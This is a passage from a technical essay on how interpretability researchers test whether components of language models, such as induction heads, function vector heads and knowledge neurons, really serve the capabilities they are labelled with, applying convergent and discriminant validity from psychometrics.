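Disabling the heads was the most direct test. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the described operation in such models and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. Its researchers replaced a head's real attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. The replacement avoided 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65%, and matching on two tokens at once added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained by the description.

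Later work confirms that induction heads are common but gives mixed evidence that models depend on them for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in all eight small open models it examined, where a random head would score about 0.01. Disabling the single top head significantly reduced performance on a copying task in three of the models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater harm. These results show that a high score is a poor guide to how much a model depends on one head. Induction heads may still be important for copying, because others may fill in for the disabled one.

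### The link that failed

Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect" and had no ablations for their large models.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the proposal in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt gives worked examples of a task (here ten), then a new case to complete. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and scored the head by how much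 the correct answer's probability rose.

The top 2% of heads by each score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the rest had 5 to 15%. But in most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Disabling induction heads could therefore hurt performance by removing heads that also carried information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by sparing the top function vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa.

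In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still did substantial harm, and the gap grew with model size. But on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less so as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind had a clear effect on that measure.

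"In-context learning" had two meanings, improvement over the course of a long text and learning a task from examples. Cronbach and Meehl warned about this problem. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. Olsson and colleagues explicitly separated the two meanings and chose the first, but readers could easily apply their conclusion to the second.

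The label "induction head" is still valid after this result, because it names an operation and the evidence from attention patterns, weights and training still supports it. "The mechanism of in-context learning" is a capability label, and it was wrong for few-shot learning in larger models. Someone who relied on it to remove few-shot learning from one of those models would have disabled the wrong heads.

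The relationship between the two kinds of head is less clear. In the Pythia models, a series with public snapshots from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, but that fits badly with the damage from disabling function vector heads that have low induction scores. To test whether a model needs induction heads to develop function vector heads, one would have to remove induction heads during training, because ablating a finished model cannot show this.

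### When a prediction fails

The main objection to nomological networks is that a failed prediction does not show what went wrong. Physicist Pierre Duhem and philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no hypothesis can be tested alone, because every test also assumes that the instruments work and the conditions are right. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, noting that the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. If disabling a head has no effect, the head may be irrelevant, the ablation method may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not activate the mechanism. Similarly, the layers that a tracing method identified for a fact turned out to be a poor guide to where editing that fact works. The fault could have been in the tracing, the editing, or the idea that the fact has a location.

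Researchers can weaken this objection by varying the assumptions one at a time. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations replaced each head's output with its average. To check that this method hadn't produced their result, they repeated the experiment with zeros and with the outputs of randomly chosen heads, and the findings held. They also separated the two kinds of head and ran both measures of in-context learning. A defender of the broad label could still blame the choice of tasks, but would have to explain why 19 varied tasks all biased the result in the same direction.

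Researchers can also abuse the freedom to revise a network by adding exceptions until any label fits. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data after each revision, ideally before anyone publishes the revised theory. By that standard, the stepping-stone idea is still a conjecture, because Yin and Steinhardt proposed it to explain the training data in which they noticed the pattern.

New data alone cannot make up for a vague theory of the construct, because such a theory makes few firm predictions and its failures are easy to explain away. The label "induction head" holds up well partly because the function it describes concerns repeated tokens, which researchers can define exactly. A theory of deception also has to say what the model believes and intends, so a failed prediction has many more possible causes.

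### Modular addition: reading the algorithm from the weights

The most complete network of this kind concerns a model trained on a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The model first memorized those pairs and only much later began to answer the rest correctly, a delayed change known as *grokking*.

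Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the trained model uses. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies w_k = 2πk/113. For inputs a and b, the procedure is:

1. The embedding matrix turns each number into sines and cosines, such as cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a).
2. The attention heads and MLP block multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b), following the trigonometric rules for adding angles. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
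3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a logit built from cos(w_k(a+b−c)), added over the frequencies.

Each cosine is largest when c equals a+b modulo 113. For other values of c, the cosines of different frequencies tend to cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

If this account is right, the weights mapping neurons to logits should contain ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies the main model used. A matrix built from only those ten directions differed from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. The predicted functions of a+b explained 93 to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations along these directions. Interventions also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the model's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed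 the ten directions from the MLP's output, the model did worse than uniform guessing.

It is hard to think of a rival description that would predict all of this. The account specifies what each stage computes, and the researchers could replace parts of the model with the formulas and check that it still worked. For the Llama-7B arithmetic heads, by contrast, a drop in accuracy fits both "does addition" and "fetches the operands".

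The timing in training was less straightforward than for induction heads. The mechanism developed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as the model lost its memorized answers. A researcher who expected a mechanism and its ability to appear together would have wrongly rejected this one. Researchers who make predictions about training therefore have to state whether something else could hide the ability at first.

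The case is also unusually favorable. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one, and the network has no other task that might use the same parts. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on this task. Their success shows that a capability claim can have very strong support, but it gives little reason to expect equally clean descriptions of a large model's components.

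### Which parts of a mechanism carry over to other models

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, distinguishes five ways in which two models might share a mechanism. Their components may perform the same function, sit at similar depths, develop at similar points in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. A mechanism can generalize in some of these ways but not others.

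Trott tested two of these predictions, when and where a head forms, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, a pattern that induction heads depend on. The study covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random initialization. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size, though slightly earlier and more strongly in larger ones. Their positions were much less consistent. Even in the smallest model, the strongest head could be in layer 3 or layer 4. A nomological network for such a head should therefore predict when it forms more confidently than where. The study measured only what the heads attend to, so it does not establish that they all serve the same purpose.

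The same function can also have different implementations. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and then shifts its attention one position forward. Like other induction heads, it continues repeated text, but it works with earlier heads in a different way. For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found the pattern of sines and cosines in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. But according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), earlier work found that models without attention can solve the task by algorithms that do not use these trigonometric rules.

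A researcher explaining only one model can leave these links out, but anyone who applies a label to another model needs them, and needs to test the component's importance as well as its presence. Yin and Steinhardt found heads with high induction scores at every model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, these heads mattered about as much for few-shot learning as function vector heads did, but in the larger models they hardly mattered.

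## Convergent validity: whether independent methods pick the same component

A single method can give a component a high score for reasons unrelated to its label. For example, zeroing an attention head may lower accuracy only because it gives later layers unusual inputs. To test convergent validity, researchers therefore check whether two methods that rest on different assumptions, and so are unlikely to produce the same error, select the same components.

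### Measuring agreement

One common measure of agreement between two methods is rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, which compares how the methods order all the components by score. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The other common measure is the Jaccard index, which compares only the top components from each method. It is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each method selects 20 heads and 10 appear in both sets, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

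Most heads in the Llama-7B screening had little effect, so a rank correlation would mostly reflect the order of those heads. The Jaccard index ignores them but depends on how many components the researcher keeps, so it is best to report it for several set sizes.

Two methods will also agree to some extent by luck. Suppose each picks a fraction p of the components at random. A given component is in both sets with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected index is therefore about

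J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two randomly chosen sets have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05 when each holds 10% of the model's components, and 0.33 when each holds half. An index of 0.33 is therefore good evidence that two methods agree if the circuits they pick are small, but no evidence if each circuit takes up half the model.

The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be picked. If both methods mostly pick components from the later half of the network, their sets will overlap more than the formula predicts, even if their picks are otherwise unrelated. If each set contains 10% of all components, drawn only from that half, the chance level rises from 0.05 to 0.11. A fairer baseline would use random sets with the same mix of layers and component types as the real ones.

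### Correcting for noise

Two methods can measure the same thing and still disagree because their scores are noisy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one attribution method that gave some connections a positive score on one sample of prompts, so they seemed to help the model, and a negative score on another, so they seemed to hurt it.

If the reliability of each method is known, there is a standard correction. Random errors do not change how two scores vary together, but they add to the variance of each score, which lowers the correlation. With r_xy as the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy as the two reliabilities, the estimated correlation without noise is

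r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a rank correlation of 0.36 between the scores of two attribution methods. Correcting for unreliability would raise this to 0.45 if both methods had a reliability of 0.8, and the methods would largely be measuring different things. If both reliabilities were 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 0.90, and noise would explain most of the disagreement.

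Researchers can estimate reliability by scoring the components on two halves of the prompts and correlating the results. The correlation, r, is the reliability for half the prompts, and the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts it to a value for the full set. In an example from Mechanistic Validity, a reliability of 0.6 with 50 prompts implies 0.75 with 100.

The correction is inaccurate if the two methods' errors are correlated. When both methods use the same prompts, an unusual batch can push both scores in the same direction. The observed correlation is then already too high, and the correction raises it further. Using separate prompts for each method avoids this.

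The formula does not apply to the Jaccard index, but researchers can compare the overlap between methods with the overlap between circuits found by a single method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The top 5% of connections overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average, against about 0.03 by chance. Some of the differences may be real because the variants are not identical, but these figures suggest that an overlap of 1 between two methods is an unrealistic target.

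### Which methods count as independent

Agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation is weak evidence for a label, because both remove a head's contribution and measure the loss on the same prompts, and they differ only in what they replace it with. For example, neither method distinguishes a head that performs addition from one that only fetches the operands.

A weight-based method and a causal method have less in common. Reading a head's weights requires no prompts and does not disturb the model, but it can select a head whose weights suit a function it never performs in practice, or miss one that works through later layers. Ablation avoids these problems but can disrupt later layers. Both methods would select the same wrong head only if two unrelated errors coincided. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models, induction scores from random text agreed with measures computed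 from weights. This agreement is therefore fairly strong evidence.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires the two methods to come from different "evidence families", such as causal and structural, so two kinds of ablation do not count. But the same page counts any two rows of its methods table as a valid test, including activation patching and its gradient-based approximation, which are both causal. The family names are only a rough guide, and it is more useful to ask what could make both methods wrong at once.

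*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) found that attribution patching and activation patching correlated at .983 in Llama-3.1-70B and shared 19 of their top 20 heads. This agreement is little evidence for a label, because attribution patching is an approximation of activation patching. It shows that the approximation works, not what the heads do. The study also scored heads by how closely their outputs resembled brain recordings from people solving the same pattern puzzles. Across 17 models, that score and the patching score had an average correlation of only .017.

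### One method may be faulty

Mechanistic Validity reports almost no overlap (a Jaccard index near 0) between a weight-based circuit and an attribution circuit for subject-verb agreement. It offers three possible explanations: one method is faulty, the methods track different real properties, or the construct is underspecified. It does not settle which is right, but the explanations have different testable consequences.

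If a method is faulty, it should also fail in cases where researchers know the answer or have a better measurement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared ablation methods in this way for 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation of component importance with this reference was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

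Li and Janson's explanation is that ablation does damage in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that later components treat the input as a different one or as something absent from training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. Any constant deletes the same information, so the extra damage done by other constants must come from spoofing. For the median component, this "optimal" ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. It also had the highest correlation with the reference, at 0.907.

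The Llama-7B screening also used zeros as replacement values, so spoofing may account for part of its accuracy losses. Similar methods are therefore most informative when they disagree. If two methods differ only in the replacement value, a large difference in their results suggests a problem with at least one of the values.

### The methods may track different things

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two ways of finding heads that deal with concepts such as "antonym" or "cause and effect". They used seven concepts and three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

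For the causal score, they used much the same patching test that Yin and Steinhardt used to find function vector heads. For the encoding score, they measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether the outputs were more similar when both prompts were about the same concept, even if the prompts' formats differed. They call the top heads on this score *concept vector* heads.

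The two lists overlapped little, sharing between zero and four of their top 20 heads, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, they shared six of their top 100. Two sets of 100 drawn at random from the whole model would share about two, but both kinds of head tend to be in similar layers. If both lists came from the same third of the model, they would share about six heads by chance.

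Patching within a single format might favor heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues inserted activations from one format into another. In all six combinations, the top five heads included at least one of the usual function vector heads and no concept vector heads.

Both sets still passed a test suited to them. The researchers summed the outputs of each set and used the result to steer the model toward antonyms in prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations. For the word "salty", the function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model produce an opening bracket, as if it were about to give a lettered answer. The concept vectors from these two formats raised "sweet" by 49 and 35 points. Each set succeeds at something the other does less well, as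 we would expect if the methods track different real properties. Labelling both sets "antonym heads" would hide this difference.

How the two sets are related is less clear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vector heads may recognize a task that function vector heads then carry out, or that concept vector heads may be a backup. The later study by Pinier and colleagues found that concept vector heads do matter for performance, at least on pattern puzzles. Removing heads in order of their concept score lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing random heads, compared with 42.6 points for function vector heads. For concept vector heads, however, the largest loss came after removing about a fifth of all heads, and a set that large may include many function vector heads.

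### The construct may be underspecified

The original study of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one when average activations replaced everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. When the paper ablated connections between components instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when it used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different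 combination of such choices.

Some of these differences arise because each kind of ablation tests a slightly different task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know exactly how the model works. One such program reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the compiled model has a connection that carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this position information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but replacing the activations with those from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit can omit it.

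Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three search algorithms did not fully recover it. But those algorithms replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so. Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that this kind of ablation requires, and all three recovered it perfectly. The disagreement disappeared once Miller and colleagues had decided whether tracking position was part of the task. If a more precise definition resolves a disagreement, the construct was underspecified and the methods were sound. Researchers studying the indirect object task similarly have to decide whether the circuit includes working out that a name should come next, or only choosing which name.

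A more precise definition may not always be enough, because a model may have more than one circuit for a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that three widely used search methods can each find several good circuits for the same task, with little overlap among them. In that case, researchers can learn little about either of two methods from a low Jaccard index between their circuits. They can check for this by running each method several times before comparing it with another.

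### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Methods can also agree because they share an error, and a method can score well on a benchmark because both rest on the same assumptions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared localization methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were the best at finding circuits. The benchmark scores each circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit. It does not measure whether two methods select the same components.

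This favors methods that also use counterfactual activations. Arad and colleagues, who organized a competition on the benchmark, report scores for two versions of *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each connection. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the counterfactual version was 0.03 away from the full model's behavior, while a version using average activations was 0.29 away. Random circuits were 0.75 away. The benchmark also includes an artificial model with a known circuit, where the score is the chance that a method ranks a real member of the circuit above a non-member. On this model, the counterfactual version scored 0.73 and the averaging version 0.78. One artificial model is not enough to establish which version is better in general, but the counterfactual version's large lead on GPT-2 may depend a lot on how the benchmark tests circuits.

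Combining methods helps less when they share errors. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged three attribution methods that all approximate the same intervention. On the private test set, the combination's mean score on a measure of circuit performance was 1.59, the same as the strongest method's alone. On the public set, the combination did slightly better. Adding *edge pruning*, which learns which connections to keep, raised the private score to 1.83. Edge pruning was not fully independent either, because its search started from one of the attribution methods' scores.

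Prompts are another common source of shared bias. If every arithmetic prompt writes its numbers as words, then ablation, patching and a probe could all select a head that reads number words. Researchers therefore need to vary the prompts along with the method. Even then, two independent methods could both select a head that matters for many tasks, not just arithmetic. Researchers can detect this only by testing other capabilities too.

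## Discriminant validity: whether the component serves this capability and not others

A head that marks each token's position in the text might matter for arithmetic, translation and grammar. "Arithmetic head" would be a bad name for it, because similar evidence would support "translation head". Bair and colleagues found "universal heads", which show that such components exist.

### Reverse inference

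Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret brain scans. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) discusses *reverse inference*, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is under way. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a classic case involving the anterior cingulate cortex. Early studies found that this brain region responds to conflict between competing responses, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Researchers later found that physical or mental effort activates the region even when there is no conflict.

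Bayes' theorem shows how weak such an inference can be. Suppose a head is active on 90% of arithmetic prompts and 30% of other prompts, and 5% of all prompts involve arithmetic. Then

P(arithmetic | active) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

In 1,000 prompts, the head is active on 45 of the 50 that involve arithmetic and 285 of the 950 that do not, so a prompt on which it is active has about a 14% probability of involving arithmetic. That probability would rise only to 15% if the head were active on every arithmetic prompt, but to 83% if its activity on other prompts fell from 30% to 1%.

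The result also depends on how common arithmetic is. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that the prior probability of a mental process depends on the task people do in the scanner. Likewise, if half the prompts in a test set involve arithmetic, 75% of the same head's arithmetic signals are correct. If someone then used the head to monitor ordinary traffic, where arithmetic is rarer, most of its signals would be false.

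The *selectivity ratio*, the ratio of the two activity rates, is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 and does not depend on how common arithmetic is. Activity in the head triples the odds that a prompt involves arithmetic, from 1:19 to 3:19. Reverse inference therefore provides some evidence here, though it is weak. Poldrack takes a similar view of reverse inference from brain scans, which is not deductively valid but can be informative, depending on how selective the region is.

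### Testing related tasks

Ablation studies can use a similar ratio, dividing the drop in performance on the target task by the drop on a comparison task. Removing head 22 in layer 17 of Llama-7B lowered accuracy by 53.9 percentage points on addition, 22.1 on subtraction and 3.2 on division. The ratio of the addition drop to the subtraction drop is 2.4, and its ratio to the division drop is about 17. But the intact model was much worse at division, so it had less accuracy to lose. Relative to the original accuracy, the drops were 56% on addition and 6% on division, which lowers the ratio to 9. The ratio also becomes unstable when the comparison drop is close to zero, so researchers should report both drops alongside it. Later work on six tasks uses the difference between the drops instead.

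The comparison task determines which rival labels the study can rule out. If removing a head labeled "arithmetic" does not affect translation, the head is probably not general-purpose, but it could still be one that detects number words. The most useful comparison tasks are as similar to arithmetic as possible but require no calculation.

| Comparison task | What the head may do if ablation harms this task too |
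|---|---|
| Repeat the second number in a problem | Fetch operands |
| Write "thirty-seven" in digits | Read number words |
| Say which of two numbers is larger | Represent the size of numbers |
| Continue a passage that contains no numbers | Support language processing in general |

A small effect on other tasks is not enough to show that a component serves a particular capability, because suppressing a component that does nothing would also leave other tasks unchanged. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several ways of finding neurons for particular facts. Suppressing the neurons found by one earlier method affected other knowledge the least, but it also did less to remove the target fact.

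### Matched random components

Removing enough of a model harms almost any task, so researchers also need to know how much harm removing a random set of components would do. The random set should contain the same number and type of components, since an MLP block usually has a larger effect than a single attention head. It should also come from the same layers and, ideally, have outputs of similar size. Researchers need many random sets to see the range of possible effects. If removing the selected set does more harm than removing any of 99 random sets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

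The random-component control shows that a set of components matters but not which capability it serves, because ablating a universal head would also do more harm than ablating random heads. Researchers therefore need to include random components and related tasks in the same study.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes need another control because a complex enough probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the model does not represent the property in a usable form. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word a random part of speech, the same wherever it appeared. A probe could learn this *control task* only by memorizing which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus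 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from word identity being easier to read there.

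Later papers criticized the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the paper, but another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the model's representations make the random tags easier to learn. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), however, found that selectivity agreed closely with an alternative control. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025),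 and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probes.

A probe can pass a control task and still detect a different concept from the one it is labeled with. For example, a probe for "this prompt needs arithmetic" might detect digits instead. It would do much better than a probe trained on random labels, because the model represents digits. Researchers can expose this error with prompts that contain digits but need no arithmetic, such as prompts with dates or phone numbers. Studies of lie detectors use the same approach with concepts that often accompany lying.

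### Double dissociation

Suppose removing a head ruins three-digit addition but does not affect the completion of common phrases. Neuropsychologists call this a *single dissociation*. It may only mean that addition is more fragile, in which case removing many other heads would produce the same pattern. A *double dissociation* also requires a second head whose removal impairs phrase completion more than addition. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both results.

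Neuropsychologists often took double dissociations as evidence for separate modules, each dedicated to one function. In 1995 the cognitive scientist David Plaut showed that they can arise without such modules. He damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced written words through their meanings. Depending on where the damage was, the network became worse at either abstract or concrete words, although no part was dedicated to either. One set of connections refined the network's estimate of a word's meaning, which helped concrete words more because their meanings had more features, so it would have been a mistake to label those connections "concrete word connections". Plaut also found that lesions of equal size could have quite different effects, so a single case could be misleading.

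One reply is that such results may be limited to small networks, since John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reported in the same year that large enough networks without separate parts produced only single dissociations. Another reply is that a capability label doesn't require a module. The double dissociation in Plaut's network correctly revealed functional specialization, but for an operation rather than a class of words. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend on different components to different degrees, but it doesn't establish what those components do.

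Researchers can also mistake two formats for two capabilities. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes *forward inference*, in which different patterns of brain activity during two tasks count as evidence that the tasks involve different processes. This assumes that a single process would use the same regions in both tasks. The assumption would fail if a language model used one set of heads to add numbers in an equation and another to add them in a sentence. Researchers can check for this by testing both tasks in both formats. They can also repeat the tests while ablating many different sets of components, whereas neuropsychologists depend on the injuries their patients happen to have.

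### A statistical test for discriminant validity

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a hypothesis test. The test asks whether an algorithm's score predicts an intended outcome better than an outcome it should not be predicting. For a law school admissions score, the intended outcome might be first-year grades and the unintended one race. With one outcome of each kind, the test has four steps:

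1. Use held-out data to convert the score into a probability of the intended outcome, and separately into a probability of the unintended one. This calibration allows for the score having been built for only one of them.
2. For each person, calculate the prediction error, or loss, on both outcomes.
3. Subtract the loss on the intended outcome from the loss on the unintended outcome.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less, using a rank-based test that does not assume a normal distribution.

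The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the unintended outcome at least as well as the intended one:

H₀: E[L_unintended − L_intended] ≤ 0

The score passes only if the data reject this hypothesis, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims discriminant validity. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied a version of the test with three intended outcomes (first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam) to a model that predicts law school grades from earlier grades and test scores. The model passed for gender but failed for race. Results for COMPAS, a tool that courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, did not show that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25.

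However, calibration does not remove the influence of base rates, as Coston intends it to. If a score contains no information about an outcome, calibration turns it into a constant equal to the outcome's frequency p. Under log loss, a common error measure, the expected loss is then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The lowest expected log loss a useless score can achieve is 0.69 when the base rate p is 0.5, but only 0.25 when p is 0.93, the share of people in the law school data recorded as white. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts above-median grades. AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, does not depend on base rates. The original model's AUROC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so its failure does not depend on this problem. But the problem may explain why a second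 model, trained to hide race, also failed clearly even though its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

To apply the test to a component, a researcher could use a head's activation as the score, "needs arithmetic" as the intended outcome and "contains number words" as the unintended one. Here the base-rate problem could produce a false pass. If 5% of prompts need arithmetic and 30% contain number words, an uninformative head would have a loss of about 0.20 on arithmetic and 0.61 on number words. The prompts should therefore include equal numbers of all four combinations of the two properties, so that both outcomes have a base rate of 50% and neither predicts the other. A researcher who tests many heads also has to correct for the number of tests. With the correction Coston uses, the lowest p-value among Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would have to be below about 0.00005.

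This version tests only whether a head tracks arithmetic. To test whether arithmetic depends on the head, a researcher could ablate it and replace prediction loss with the harm to performance on matched pairs of prompts. The burden of proof would stay the same, with the null hypothesis that removing the head harms a related task at least as much as it harms arithmetic.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for neurons that express individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they raised a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up its effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

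Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selects neurons with high attribution scores for a fact, then discards those that do not recur across most of the differently worded prompts for that fact. The second step is a discriminant control because it removes neurons that respond to a particular wording. About four of BERT's 36,864 neurons remain for each fact.

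Setting the neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, while doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation reduced it by 1.5%. Facts about different relations, such as birthplace and occupation, shared almost no neurons. When Dai and colleagues edited the neurons' output vectors to replace a fact with a false one, the false answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, but it never did when they edited an equal number of random neurons.

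They also erased whole relations by removing 20 neurons for each and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the correct text less likely. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on the erased relation and 1.1% on the others, a selectivity ratio of about 97. For citizenship, the rises were 36.7% and 4.2%, a ratio of about 9. These results are impressive, but every comparison task tested another kind of fact, so they could not show whether the neurons are specific to factual knowledge.

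Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search method to find neurons that help BERT choose between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") words. The search found one neuron for each. The plural neuron appeared in every noun pair with "these" or "those" and in none with "this" or "that". The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons and scored in the same range on measures of localization.

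The method finds a few influential neurons for grammar as readily as for facts, so meeting its criteria is not evidence that a neuron stores knowledge. This leaves open whether the neurons for Ireland's capital also handle grammar. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the fact neurons and test grammar, then suppress the grammar neurons and test facts. If each suppression impaired only its own capability, this double dissociation would support separate labels for the two sets.

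Even the label "plural neuron" may overstate what the neuron does. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but is grammatical before singular ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. Suppressing the grammar neurons also reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so other components must contribute much to those choices.

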